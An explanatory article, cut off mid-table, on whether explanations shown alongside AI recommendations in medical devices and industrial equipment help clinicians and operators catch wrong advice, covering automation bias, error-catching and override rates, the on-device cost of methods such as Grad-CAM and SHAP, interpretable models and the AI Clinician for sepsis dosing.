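# Explanations shown to clinicians, technicians and operators before an AI recommendation is carried out

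## What an explanation before an action is meant to do

Many medical devices and industrial machines now contain software that recommends an action, such as a drug dose, a biopsy or a new valve setting. In the approval step, a person accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation before the action takes place. An explanation is information shown with the recommendation about why the system made it. The safety argument for adding one is that users will catch more wrong recommendations if they can see the reasons for them.

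### The approval step

During surgery, for example, an anaesthetist has to decide repeatedly whether to give the patient a dose of intravenous fluid, called a bolus. Both too much and too little fluid cause complications. Edwards Lifesciences, an American maker of patient monitors, sells software for this decision that runs on the bedside monitor itself rather than on a remote server (on-device AI). According to a 2025 trial protocol, *Investigating the effectiveness of an intraoperative decision support guided fluid therapy intervention*, the software uses stroke volume (the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat), variation in stroke volume, blood pressure, heart rate and the resistance of the blood vessels to predict whether fluid would help. If so, the screen shows "Fluid Bolus Suggested", but no fluid flows until the clinician starts it. The US regulator of medical devices, the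 FDA (2024), cleared an updated version on terms that left the decision to the clinician and ruled out treatment based on the suggestions alone.

Other systems make the same decision and act on it unless someone objects. In *Closed-loop assisted versus manual goal-directed fluid therapy during high-risk abdominal surgery*, a 2015 study from the University of California, Irvine, the system gave boluses by itself and the anaesthesia provider could stop any that seemed wrong. Human-factors researchers call this "management by exception", and use "management by consent" for systems that act only if a person approves. If an anaesthetist is busy with a bleeding vessel and does not respond, the patient gets no fluid under management by consent but does get it under management by exception. Under management by exception, the user must also read the explanation before the action is over.

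Some machines have no approval step. According to the FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* page, semi-automated defibrillators prompt the user to press a button that delivers the shock, while fully automated ones deliver it without user intervention. An explanation from a fully automated defibrillator could help only the people who review the event afterwards.

Waiting for approval protects the patient only if the person approving notices bad advice. One of the health risks listed in the FDA's order on Edwards-type fluid software, published in the Federal Register (2024), is that clinicians may rely too much on a recommendation distorted by a software error or an inaccurate sensor, and overload the patient with fluid. From here on, "overreliance" means accepting a wrong recommendation.

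### Kinds of explanation

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, separated general explanations, which describe how a system reaches its conclusions, from case-level explanations, which identify what mattered for one prediction. The FDA's order on fluid software requires a general explanation, since the labeling must describe how the device decides to issue recommendations. An anaesthetist looking at a single prompt needs a case-level explanation, and designers have several forms to choose from:

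- A feature attribution scores how much each input pushed the output up or down; for a fluid prompt it might credit most of the recommendation to a high variation in stroke volume.
- A heatmap is a feature attribution for images, drawn as coloured areas over the picture.
- An example-based explanation shows earlier cases that resemble the present one.
- A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have reversed the recommendation.
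- A written rationale gives the reason in ordinary sentences or as a rule.
- An uncertainty display is a number or chart showing how sure the model is of its output.
- Automation transparency, a term from control rooms and cockpits, is the display of what an automated system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next.

Many explanation methods only approximate what the model computed, so an explanation can look reasonable and still misdescribe the computation. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation, from plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to the user.

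### The safety argument

In the medical version of the argument, Amann and colleagues say that a case-level explanation lets clinicians check an individual prediction for patterns that suggest it is false, such as an unusual set of input values. The full argument has four steps.

1. The user reads the reason for the recommendation.
2. The user compares the reason with what they know about the patient or the machine.
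3. If the recommendation is wrong, the user notices a mismatch.
4. The user rejects or corrects the recommendation.

Reading an explanation takes time and attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a search for cues that something is wrong. People miss these cues when the interface is poor, when the cue is on screen too briefly, or when they lack attention, motivation or training. An anaesthetist in the middle of an operation may have only a few seconds to read a prompt.

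The comparison requires knowledge that does not come from the system. In *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy* (Gricourt, Prin Derre and colleagues, 2022), for example, anaesthetists at two French hospitals checked every bolus that a closed-loop system proposed during abdominal surgery and refused 40 of 205. They refused 26 because an irregular heartbeat, a poor pulse signal or interference from the surgery had made the measurements invalid, and the other 14 because they judged from the displayed data that the patient did not need fluid. A feature attribution would probably not have exposed the 26 bad inputs by itself. It would have pointed to the same measurement at the same value whether that value came from the patient's circulation or from a disturbed signal, so the anaesthetists had to know about the disturbance already.

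A user can notice a mismatch only if the reason looks different when the advice is wrong. For example, Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that seemed to identify high-risk patients from X-ray images, but had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive care patients. An explanation that pointed to the machine would reveal the error, because no doctor thinks that the choice of machine makes a patient ill. But if an explanation looks equally convincing beside correct and wrong advice, the user cannot tell which advice is wrong by reading it, and may find both easier to accept. Explanations can therefore reduce the number of errors users catch, even when every user reads the explanations carefully.

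Rejecting a recommendation is also demanding, since the user must overrule a system that is usually right and then work out what to do instead. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking less burdensome than blind acceptance. Otherwise it can leave overreliance unchanged or increase it. The paper also notes that novices tend to accept too much, because they detect fewer errors, while experts may reject too much.

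Direct tests of the argument have so far given it little support. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. It lists example-based explanations, feature attributions and displays of uncertainty as having no effect on that ability, though each finding rests on only one to three studies. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. People who lack knowledge of the task cannot make the comparison the argument depends on, so experiments with clinicians and trained operators are a much fairer test of it.

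### Four outcomes and two rates

A recommendation is correct or wrong, and the user accepts it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is correct | Correct acceptance | Needless override |
| Recommendation is wrong | Missed error (overreliance) | Caught error |

Two rates summarise the table, each with its own denominator:

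Error-catching rate = caught errors ÷ all wrong recommendations

Needless override rate = needless overrides ÷ all correct recommendations

The rate at which users catch wrong recommendations and the rate at which they override correct ones need to be read together, because both are 100% for a user who rejects everything and zero for one who accepts everything. An explanation helps people tell good advice from bad only if it raises the error-catching rate without a matching rise in needless overrides, or lowers needless overrides without a matching loss of caught errors.

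Needless overrides can harm patients too. In *Assisted Fluid Management Software Guidance for Intraoperative Fluid Administration*, a 2021 study of the Edwards software in 330 surgical patients, clinicians could accept or decline the software's prompts and could also give fluid boluses on their own initiative. Of the boluses the software recommended, 66% raised stroke volume by the desired amount, compared with 41% of those the clinicians initiated. This suggests that a clinician's own judgement is not automatically the safer choice. However, the comparison was exploratory and the two groups of boluses were given at different moments, so it does not measure what happens when a clinician declines a good prompt.

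Many studies of working devices report only agreement, which is not enough to calculate either rate. The French trial had a target of at least 95% agreement between system and anaesthetist. It ended early, after 19 patients, because agreement was below the target in 8 of them; overall agreement was 80%. The trial used the anaesthetist's judgement as the standard, although Gricourt and colleagues note that physicians correctly predict a patient's response to fluid only about half the time. No independent test established which of the 205 recommended boluses were right, so some of the 40 refusals may have been caught errors and some needless overrides.

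Even a correct acceptance does not prove that the advice helped, because the user might have reached the same decision alone. To account for this, participants in most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and to overlook or not seek contrary information. The term comes from the 1990s, when the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how people use automated aids in the cockpit, with support from NASA. They distinguished omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the aid did not report it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Overreliance at an approval step is a commission error. Explaining recommendations cannot prevent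 omission errors, because in those cases the system makes no recommendation.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment from the late 1990s in which 80 students flew simulated flights, tracking a target, watching gauges and reporting their position. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Six of the aid's directives contradicted the gauges or the map. On average, these students followed 3.92 of the six, so they caught about a third of the errors. One student resisted all six, while 23% followed them all. The evidence against each wrong directive was on the same screen throughout, so showing people the information that would expose an error did not ensure that they used it.

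The aid still improved overall performance because its directives were mostly right. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 for students without it. But on six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students 0.18.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply the term to people who favour an AI system's suggestion "even in the face of contradictory information". Overreliance can also come from a lack of knowledge. A clinician who checks carefully but does not know enough to recognise a wrong dose will also accept it, and needs a different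 remedy.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a device makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. Without explanations, users reject 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the correct ones. With explanations, they reject 70% and 4%, respectively.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Caught errors (of 50) | 40 | 35 |
| Missed errors | 10 | 15 |
| Needless overrides (of 950) | 95 | 38 |
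| All mistakes | 105 | 53 |
| Recommendations accepted | 865 | 927 |

With the explanations, total mistakes fall by half, but missed errors rise by half, and five more wrong doses reach patients. A researcher who counted only correct decisions would report an improvement from 89.5% to 94.7% and recommend the explanations without accounting for the patients who received those doses.

The explanations add 5 missed errors and remove 57 needless overrides, so they do more good than harm only if a missed error is less than 11.4 times as bad as a needless override (57 ÷ 5). That may well be true for a saline bolus, but it may not be for a drug whose lethal dose is close to its working dose.

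Whether explanations reduce total mistakes also depends on how often the device is wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and users kept the same rates, mistakes would rise from 150 to 170 with explanations, because missed errors would rise from 100 to 150 while needless overrides would fall only from 50 to 20. An experimenter who makes half the advice wrong to collect enough errors to count can therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same explanation. The rates of missed errors and needless overrides avoid this problem, as long as people behave the same way when errors are common as when they are rare.

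Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, helps to separate two changes that the example mixes together. As *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to AI advice, sensitivity (written *d′*) is a person's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion (*c*) is how much evidence the person demands before responding. Let *H* be the error-catching rate, *F* the needless override rate, and *z* the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

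*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

In the example, *d′* rises a little, from 2.12 to 2.28, so users with explanations are slightly better at distinguishing good advice from bad. The criterion rises much more, from 0.22 to 0.61, so they require considerably stronger grounds before rejecting a recommendation. If they had kept the old criterion with their better discrimination, they would have caught about 82% of the wrong recommendations and overridden about 9% of the correct ones, leaving 9 missed errors and 83 needless overrides. The extra missed errors therefore come entirely from a greater readiness to accept. A designer who saw these figures might keep the explanation and look for ways to make users more suspicious.

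### Why ratings of trust and usefulness are not enough

Researchers often ask users whether they trust a system, understand it or find its explanations useful. The answers help show whether people will adopt a device, but they are a poor guide to how well users catch errors. A user who accepts a wrong recommendation usually doesn't know it at the time, so can't take it into account in a rating. The users in the worked example would have good reason to praise the explanations, because they disagree with the device less often and are right more often. They would have no way of knowing from their experience that they had missed five additional errors.

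People's stated trust in a system can also differ from how they act on its advice. Skitka's students thought that about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed most of the wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. In workshops that Bjelogrlic and colleagues held at Geneva University Hospitals, staff, students and patients ranked human review of automated decisions as the most critical requirement for transparency, and 84% of participants supported it. That is good evidence of what people want from a hospital, but an experimenter would have to show reviewers known errors to learn how many wrong recommendations they would stop.

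## How a device produces an explanation in the time available

An explanation can help at the approval step only if it reaches the screen before the user decides. On-device AI has to produce it on the equipment's own processor, which is usually much weaker than a server. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, a 2026 review of AI that detects faults in motors, bearings and gearboxes, treats the explanation as one item in a time budget:

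*T*(total) = *T*(preprocessing) + *T*(model) + *T*(explanation) + *T*(communication)

The total time has to stay within the task's deadline, which may be milliseconds for an automatic shutdown, a few seconds for an anaesthetist reading a fluid prompt, and several hours for a maintenance planner. Doing everything on the device nearly eliminates communication time but usually lengthens the other three.

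Most of the time needed to produce an explanation is spent running the model again. A forward pass runs the model once, from input to output. A backward pass works back from the output to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each internal value would change the output. It typically takes as long as one or two forward passes. Some explanations need one pass of each kind, while others need hundreds of forward passes.

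### Heatmaps

Many image models are convolutional networks, which pass a picture through layers of small filters. The last of these layers outputs a set of coarse grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) combines the grids into one heatmap:

1. Run the model on the picture. Keep the feature maps *A*ₖ and the score *y* for the finding to be explained, such as "polyp".
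2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of *y* with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradients over each map. The average, *αₖ*, is that map's weight: *αₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), where *Z* is the number of cells.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and set negative values to zero, which leaves only the areas that raised the score.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and colour it.

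Computing the heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass. The result is coarser than it looks. Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, studied heatmaps for a skin-lesion classifier that turns a 224 × 224 pixel picture into maps of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels, and the smooth contours on the screen come from the enlargement in step 5. According to the review of machine faults, this interpolation can produce heatmaps that look plausible but are not faithful.

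Dehghani and colleagues also asked which heatmaps would fit on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip that controls pumps and handheld instruments. They assumed 512 kB of working memory, with 184 kB left after the system and the model were loaded. They ruled out running Grad-CAM on the chip and classed it as a method for a separate host computer, because it needs gradients, which the software that runs models on microcontrollers often cannot compute.

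An older method, CAM, passed the screening by Dehghani and colleagues. It takes each feature map's weight directly from the model's final layer, so it needs no backward pass, but it works only if the network averages each map and feeds the averages straight into that layer. Its estimated memory need was 27.6 kB, one byte for each cell of 576 maps. The researchers did not run the methods on a physical microcontroller.

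An accelerator chip can also suit prediction better than explanation. In *Performance Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Implementation on Two Edge Devices*, Ćojbašić, Despenić and colleagues ran an emergency-vehicle detector on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 5 with an add-on AI accelerator and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, which has a built-in graphics processor. They report that the Raspberry Pi is typically faster at detection alone, but that the Jetson was faster with Grad-CAM added, because the Raspberry Pi had to split the processing.

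### Shapley values

Shapley values are feature attributions borrowed from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. For a model with *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every subset *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the subset, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when it knows only those inputs. The second bracket is the change that input *i* makes when it joins the subset. The first is a weight, chosen so that *φᵢ* equals the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive.

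In an invented example, a model estimates the chance that fluid will help a patient from two inputs, variation in stroke volume and blood pressure. Its estimate is 30% with neither input, 60% with only variation in stroke volume, 40% with only blood pressure, and 90% with both. Variation in stroke volume adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 40 points. Blood pressure adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values sum to 60 points, the difference between 30% and 90%. Shapley values are therefore easy to draw as a bar chart in which the bars, added to the starting value, give the prediction.

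The exact calculation becomes slow because the number of subsets doubles with each added input. *ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) illustrates the method with a heart-disease model that has three inputs and therefore only eight subsets. Twenty inputs have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. If the model takes one millisecond per run, the exact calculation takes about 17 minutes for twenty inputs and 12 days for thirty.

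### Shortcuts and what they give up

The usual remedy is to run the model on a sample of subsets and estimate the rest. At one millisecond per run, a sample of 500 takes half a second. KernelSHAP, a widely used version of this method, fits a weighted regression to the sampled outputs and uses its coefficients as the attributions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a related regression for insulin doses, with constraints that push the explanations towards what doctors expect.

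Sampling makes explanations less precise, so two explanations of the same case can rank the inputs differently. With simple random sampling, halving the error takes four times as many runs. Half a second is also a low estimate. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software substitutes a value, often taken from earlier cases. If it averages over 100 earlier patients for each subset, 500 subsets need 50,000 runs and take 50 seconds.

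Designers can instead attribute the output to groups of related inputs. The review of machine faults suggests doing this for sensors and frequency bands. Twenty inputs in six groups have only 64 subsets, so an exact answer takes 64 milliseconds at one millisecond per subset. However, the user learns only that "blood pressure readings" mattered, not which one.

The TreeSHAP algorithm, which works only for models built from decision trees, uses their branching structure to calculate Shapley values without running through every subset. This avoids sampling error. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, timed it on an ordinary computer with models that detect attacks on networked devices. Explaining one decision took 1.3 milliseconds for a single tree, 3.3 for XGBoost (a sequence of trees, each correcting the ones before) and 126 for a random forest (an average over many trees). All three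 models were about equally accurate, so a designer who compared only accuracy could choose the random forest, whose explanations take about 40 times as long as XGBoost's. Tolay also points out that TreeSHAP's values for XGBoost add up in log-odds by default. An interface that labels them as percentage points would mislead the user.

Another approach is to train a second network in advance to output the attributions directly. The device then needs only one extra pass, however many inputs there are. The second network makes its own errors, which are likely to be largest for cases unlike its training data. The main model is also more likely to be wrong in those cases, which is when the user most needs an accurate explanation.

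Integrated gradients avoid subsets altogether. The method moves step by step from a baseline input *x′*, such as a black image or a healthy machine, to the actual input *x*, and adds up the gradients along the way:

*IGᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*.

Fifty steps need fifty forward and backward passes, however many inputs the model has. But the attributions depend on the baseline, so a different choice of "normal" can change which inputs appear to matter. Siddique and colleagues report doubling the energy efficiency of such methods on specialised chips, with comparable accuracy, by replacing exact multiplications with approximate ones.

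### Similar cases and counterfactuals

The device can find similar earlier cases by taking the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, comparing it with stored lists for the training cases, and showing the nearest matches. The comparison is quick, but storage can be a problem. Dehghani and colleagues trained their classifier on 7,010 pictures. Storing a list of 576 one-byte values for each picture would take up about 4 MB, twice the permanent storage of the microcontroller they assumed, and the pictures themselves would need more space. Most networks do not use earlier cases when they compute an output, so the matches show which cases are similar in the network's internal representation and only indirectly why it made the recommendation.

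To produce a counterfactual, the software searches for the input *x′* that changes the recommendation and is closest to the actual input *x*, for example "no fluid if variation in stroke volume had been 9% instead of 14%". Testing each candidate requires a forward pass, so 200 candidates take 0.2 seconds at one millisecond each. A short search may miss the closest change. Even a thorough one can return something impossible, such as a younger patient, unless the designer holds constant the inputs that cannot vary. Several different changes may also be equally close, and the screen usually has room for only one or two.

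### Uncertainty from repeated passes

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training. The device runs the same input *K* times, each time with different parts switched off, and gets slightly different predictions. It uses their average as its prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with pharmacists in which the system generated 50 predictions for each picture of dispensed pills and displayed them as a histogram.

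*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Fifty may therefore be enough in some applications, but they would still take more than three seconds on a model that needs 65 milliseconds per picture. According to *SNAP-UQ* (2025), methods that need several passes are often impractical on chips that run on milliwatts. It proposes a single-pass alternative in which small add-on modules predict each layer's activity from the layer before, and a large prediction error is a sign of trouble. This method scored about 0.9 at separating the model's failures from its successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *TCUQ* (2025) also uses a single pass and checks whether the model's signals are consistent from one moment to the next.

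A prediction with a narrow spread can still be wrong, because all the thinned-out networks come from the same training data and can make the same mistake. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Monte Carlo dropout often underestimates the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A device may therefore report too little uncertainty for a kind of patient missing from its training data.

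### Measured costs

Recent measurements come from such different tasks and hardware that they give only a rough idea of scale. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026) timed attribution methods on a T4, a server graphics processor, including LIME, which fits a simple model to many altered copies of a case. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) ran SHAP, a family of software for estimating Shapley values, on a Raspberry Pi 4 that monitored refrigerated goods. In *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026), a Raspberry Pi 5 detected objects on camera and used a language model to write alerts about them. *A Performance Study of Deep Neural Network Representations of Interpretable ML* (Schauer, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2025) measured a simple valve-fault model whose steps an engineer can read directly.

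| Explanation | Hardware | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | T4 | 13 ms | *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* |
| KernelSHAP, 100 samples | T4 | 31 ms | *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* |
| LIME | T4 | 283 ms on average | *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* |
| SHAP | Raspberry Pi 4 | Average processor use of 2.42%, against 1.89% without | *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* |
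| Written alert | Raspberry Pi 5 | About 43 s, against 65 ms to detect the object | *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* |
| Readable model, no separate explanation | Small board with AI accelerator | 0.05 ms and 0.12 mJ for the whole prediction | Schauer and colleagues |

On a small computer, an attribution is often fast enough, but a written rationale from a language model can arrive long after the decision. A device with a fixed deadline also has to allow for explanations that take much longer than average. The slowest 1% of LIME explanations took about 670 milliseconds or more, over twice the average.

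Many designers save computing by explaining only some outputs. The Raspberry Pi 4 ran SHAP only when it predicted a temperature breach. *HED-ID*, a system that detects network attacks, needed 3–4 milliseconds per explanation, which its designers consider acceptable for critical alerts but less suitable for continuous monitoring. A device that explains only some outputs may skip the explanations that would have exposed an error. Tolay tested rules for choosing which decisions to explain, using data that were half attacks and half normal traffic. Rules that selected about 90% of the attacks the model had missed saved only 28–32% of the computing, which suggests that many of the misses did not stand out from ordinary decisions.

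There is much less evidence from microcontrollers. *Intelligent defense at the edge*, a 2026 survey of attack detection, reports that SHAP and LIME typically need 10 to 100 model runs per explanation, which it calls prohibitive on such chips. The review of machine faults found that few studies measure anything on a real microcontroller or industrial device. It adds that compressing a model to fit a small chip can change its explanations as well as its predictions, so developers need to test the explanations again after compression.

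### Faithfulness and plausibility

A user can judge at a glance whether a heatmap is plausible, but testing its faithfulness takes an experiment. One common test is to remove the areas the heatmap marks as important and check whether the model's score falls. Dehghani and colleagues divided each picture into 196 patches and blurred them in order of importance. They also started with a blurred picture and restored the most important patches first. They combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, and CAM scored 0.94.

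The next test measured stability, which is whether the heatmap stays the same when the picture shifts slightly or gains some noise. CAM scored 0.82 out of 1. A heatmap shrunk to a single cell scored 1.00 for stability but only 0.05 for faithfulness, because it looks the same whatever the model does. A user who saw the same reassuring picture every time might mistake that consistency for reliability.

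Explanations can also be unstable. Tolay made tiny changes to network data that left the model's decision and confidence almost unchanged, then compared the five most important inputs before and after. For XGBoost, the typical overlap score was 0.67, meaning one of the five had been replaced. A clinician who saw the listed reasons change while the patient stayed the same would have grounds to doubt them.

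Faithfulness tests do not show whether an explanation would help a person find a fault in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned values in image networks with random ones. Some methods produced nearly the same heatmaps as before, so those heatmaps could not have depended much on what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed this check.

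Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on planted cues that had nothing to do with the correct answer, then checked whether explanations revealed this. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a planted cue in models that did not use it. The Mount Sinai hospital model that had learned to recognise an X-ray machine is therefore a favourable example for heatmaps, because a visible object in the wrong place is easy to notice.

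In Tolay's study, XGBoost's built-in importance scores were heavily concentrated on one input, yet retraining the model without that input barely changed its accuracy, because other inputs carried the same information. A high score therefore does not show that a model needs an input. When SHAP and integrated gradients disagree about the same vibration signal, the 2026 review of machine faults recommends testing both for faithfulness and stability and comparing them with the known physics of the fault. If neither passes, an expert should look at the case before anyone acts on it.

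### Why a faithful explanation of a wrong output can look normal

A faithful explanation describes the model's computation, but it may not reveal that the prediction is wrong. Dehghani and colleagues' classifier was right on only 67% of test pictures, but their blurring test measured faithfulness against whatever the model had predicted, right or wrong. A heatmap could therefore score highly by correctly showing which part of a harmless mole had led the model to call it a melanoma. A doctor would see colour over the mole, just as they would if the diagnosis were correct.

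Errors in the size of a recommended dose are particularly hard to see in an explanation. If a fault makes a pump's model recommend twice the right dose for every patient, each Shapley value also doubles, so the inputs keep the same order and proportions. If the software scales the bar chart to fit the screen, the chart is identical to the one for the correct dose. A user who knows the usual dose for such a patient could catch the error from the dose itself, but not from the relative lengths of the bars.

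An explanation also covers only the inputs that the model received. If those inputs omit a patient's allergy, or the fact that a technician closed a valve by hand, no attribution can include it. The recommendation can then be wrong even if all the stated reasons are true and sound.

### Inherently interpretable models

Some models are simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short decision tree, a points score or an equation with a few terms. The computation itself is the explanation, so the explanation is necessarily faithful and adds almost no running time. For example, an engineer can inspect every stage of Schauer and colleagues' valve model, which computes physically meaningful features from a pressure signal, selects ten of them and compares these with typical values for each valve state.

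Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue against explaining complex models after the fact in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. An explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, and the model would no longer be a black box. Any other explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. They would put more effort into having experts verify outputs and into models that people can understand from the start.

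The dilemma is too strict as a general rule, because a summary can leave out a lot and still be useful. It applies more strongly at the approval step, where a user has one case and a few seconds and cannot tell whether the summary fails in that case.

The main objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate, a point He and colleagues make about complex medical problems. A less accurate model gives the user more errors to catch. The size of the loss depends on the task. In Tolay's tests, a single decision tree almost equalled XGBoost on F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms (0.9854 against 0.9856). But it raised false alarms on 0.97% of normal traffic, about four times the random forest's rate of 0.23%. The tree's file was half a megabyte, probably far too large for anyone to read in full, although a person could still follow the path of a single decision.

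Replacing a model already in use is also expensive. The review of machine faults lists retraining, field debugging and recertification among the costs, and notes that models built around known physics can miss unanticipated faults. It still finds simple interpretable models generally better suited to small devices than a complex model with a computationally demanding explanation added. For many industrial uses, it favours using known physics to shape the model and a separate attribution method to check that the model still relies on credible evidence as conditions change.

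Interpretable models make some errors easier to find. If a decision tree recommends fluid whenever variation in stroke volume exceeds 13%, an anaesthetist can see the threshold and object that it does not apply to a patient with an irregular heartbeat. But the tree would show the same sensible rule for every patient above the threshold, so the anaesthetist still has to recognise the exception.

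## Fluid and vasopressor doses in intensive care

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls so low that the organs receive too little blood. Intensive care doctors can raise it with intravenous fluid, which fills the circulation, and with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. The doctors have to decide how much of each to give over the next hour, then adjust both doses as the patient responds.

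If clinicians give too little fluid or vasopressor, the patient's blood pressure stays low and organs can fail. Too much of either can kill the patient. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) explains that surplus fluid can collect in the lungs and that vasopressors can contribute to irregular heart rhythms. A dose that suits one patient can endanger another. For example, noradrenaline makes the heart pump against more resistance, which is dangerous for a patient whose infected heart valves leak.

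Doctors often disagree about the best dose, and nobody can know what a different dose would have done for the same patient, so researchers cannot easily label recommendations right or wrong. Instead, they have measured how much the advice changes the dose a doctor chooses, or invented recommendations for doses so extreme that most doctors would call them dangerous.

### The AI Clinician

Most of this research goes back to the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which action to take in each situation from the long-term results of sequences of actions. The AI Clinician did not try out doses on patients. It learned from the records of 17,083 people whom hospitals in Boston had already treated, in five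 steps:

1. Divide each patient's record into four-hour blocks.
2. Group blocks with similar measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, into 750 clusters called states.
3. Sort the doses that doctors gave into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions.
4. Estimate from the records how often each action in each state led to each of the other states, and eventually to survival or death.
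5. For each state, recommend the action with the highest expected return.

In simplified form, the expected return of action *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s′*),

where *P* is the estimated probability that the action leads to state *s′*, and *V*(*s′*) is the return from continuing with the best actions after that. If survival for 90 days counts as +100 and death as −100, a *Q*-value of 80 corresponds to a 90% chance of survival.

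Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system would have recommended. This does not prove that the doses saved them, because doctors may depart from the usual dose when a patient looks very ill, and the database may not record what they saw. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, notes that such models assume the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, which is rarely true. Critics also objected that early systems of this kind recommended nonsensical actions and undertreated the sickest patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered one such critique in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), giving further details of their method.

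A doctor at the bedside therefore has good reason to check the system's advice. A full explanation would have to cover why the system assigned the patient to a particular state and why it ranked the dose best for that state.

### The same dose with and without an explanation

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested how the AI Clinician's advice affected the prescriptions of 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor read 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw either the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different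 conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

| Information added to the patient's data | Average change in fluid | Average change in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 mL/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| AI dose | 90 mL/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
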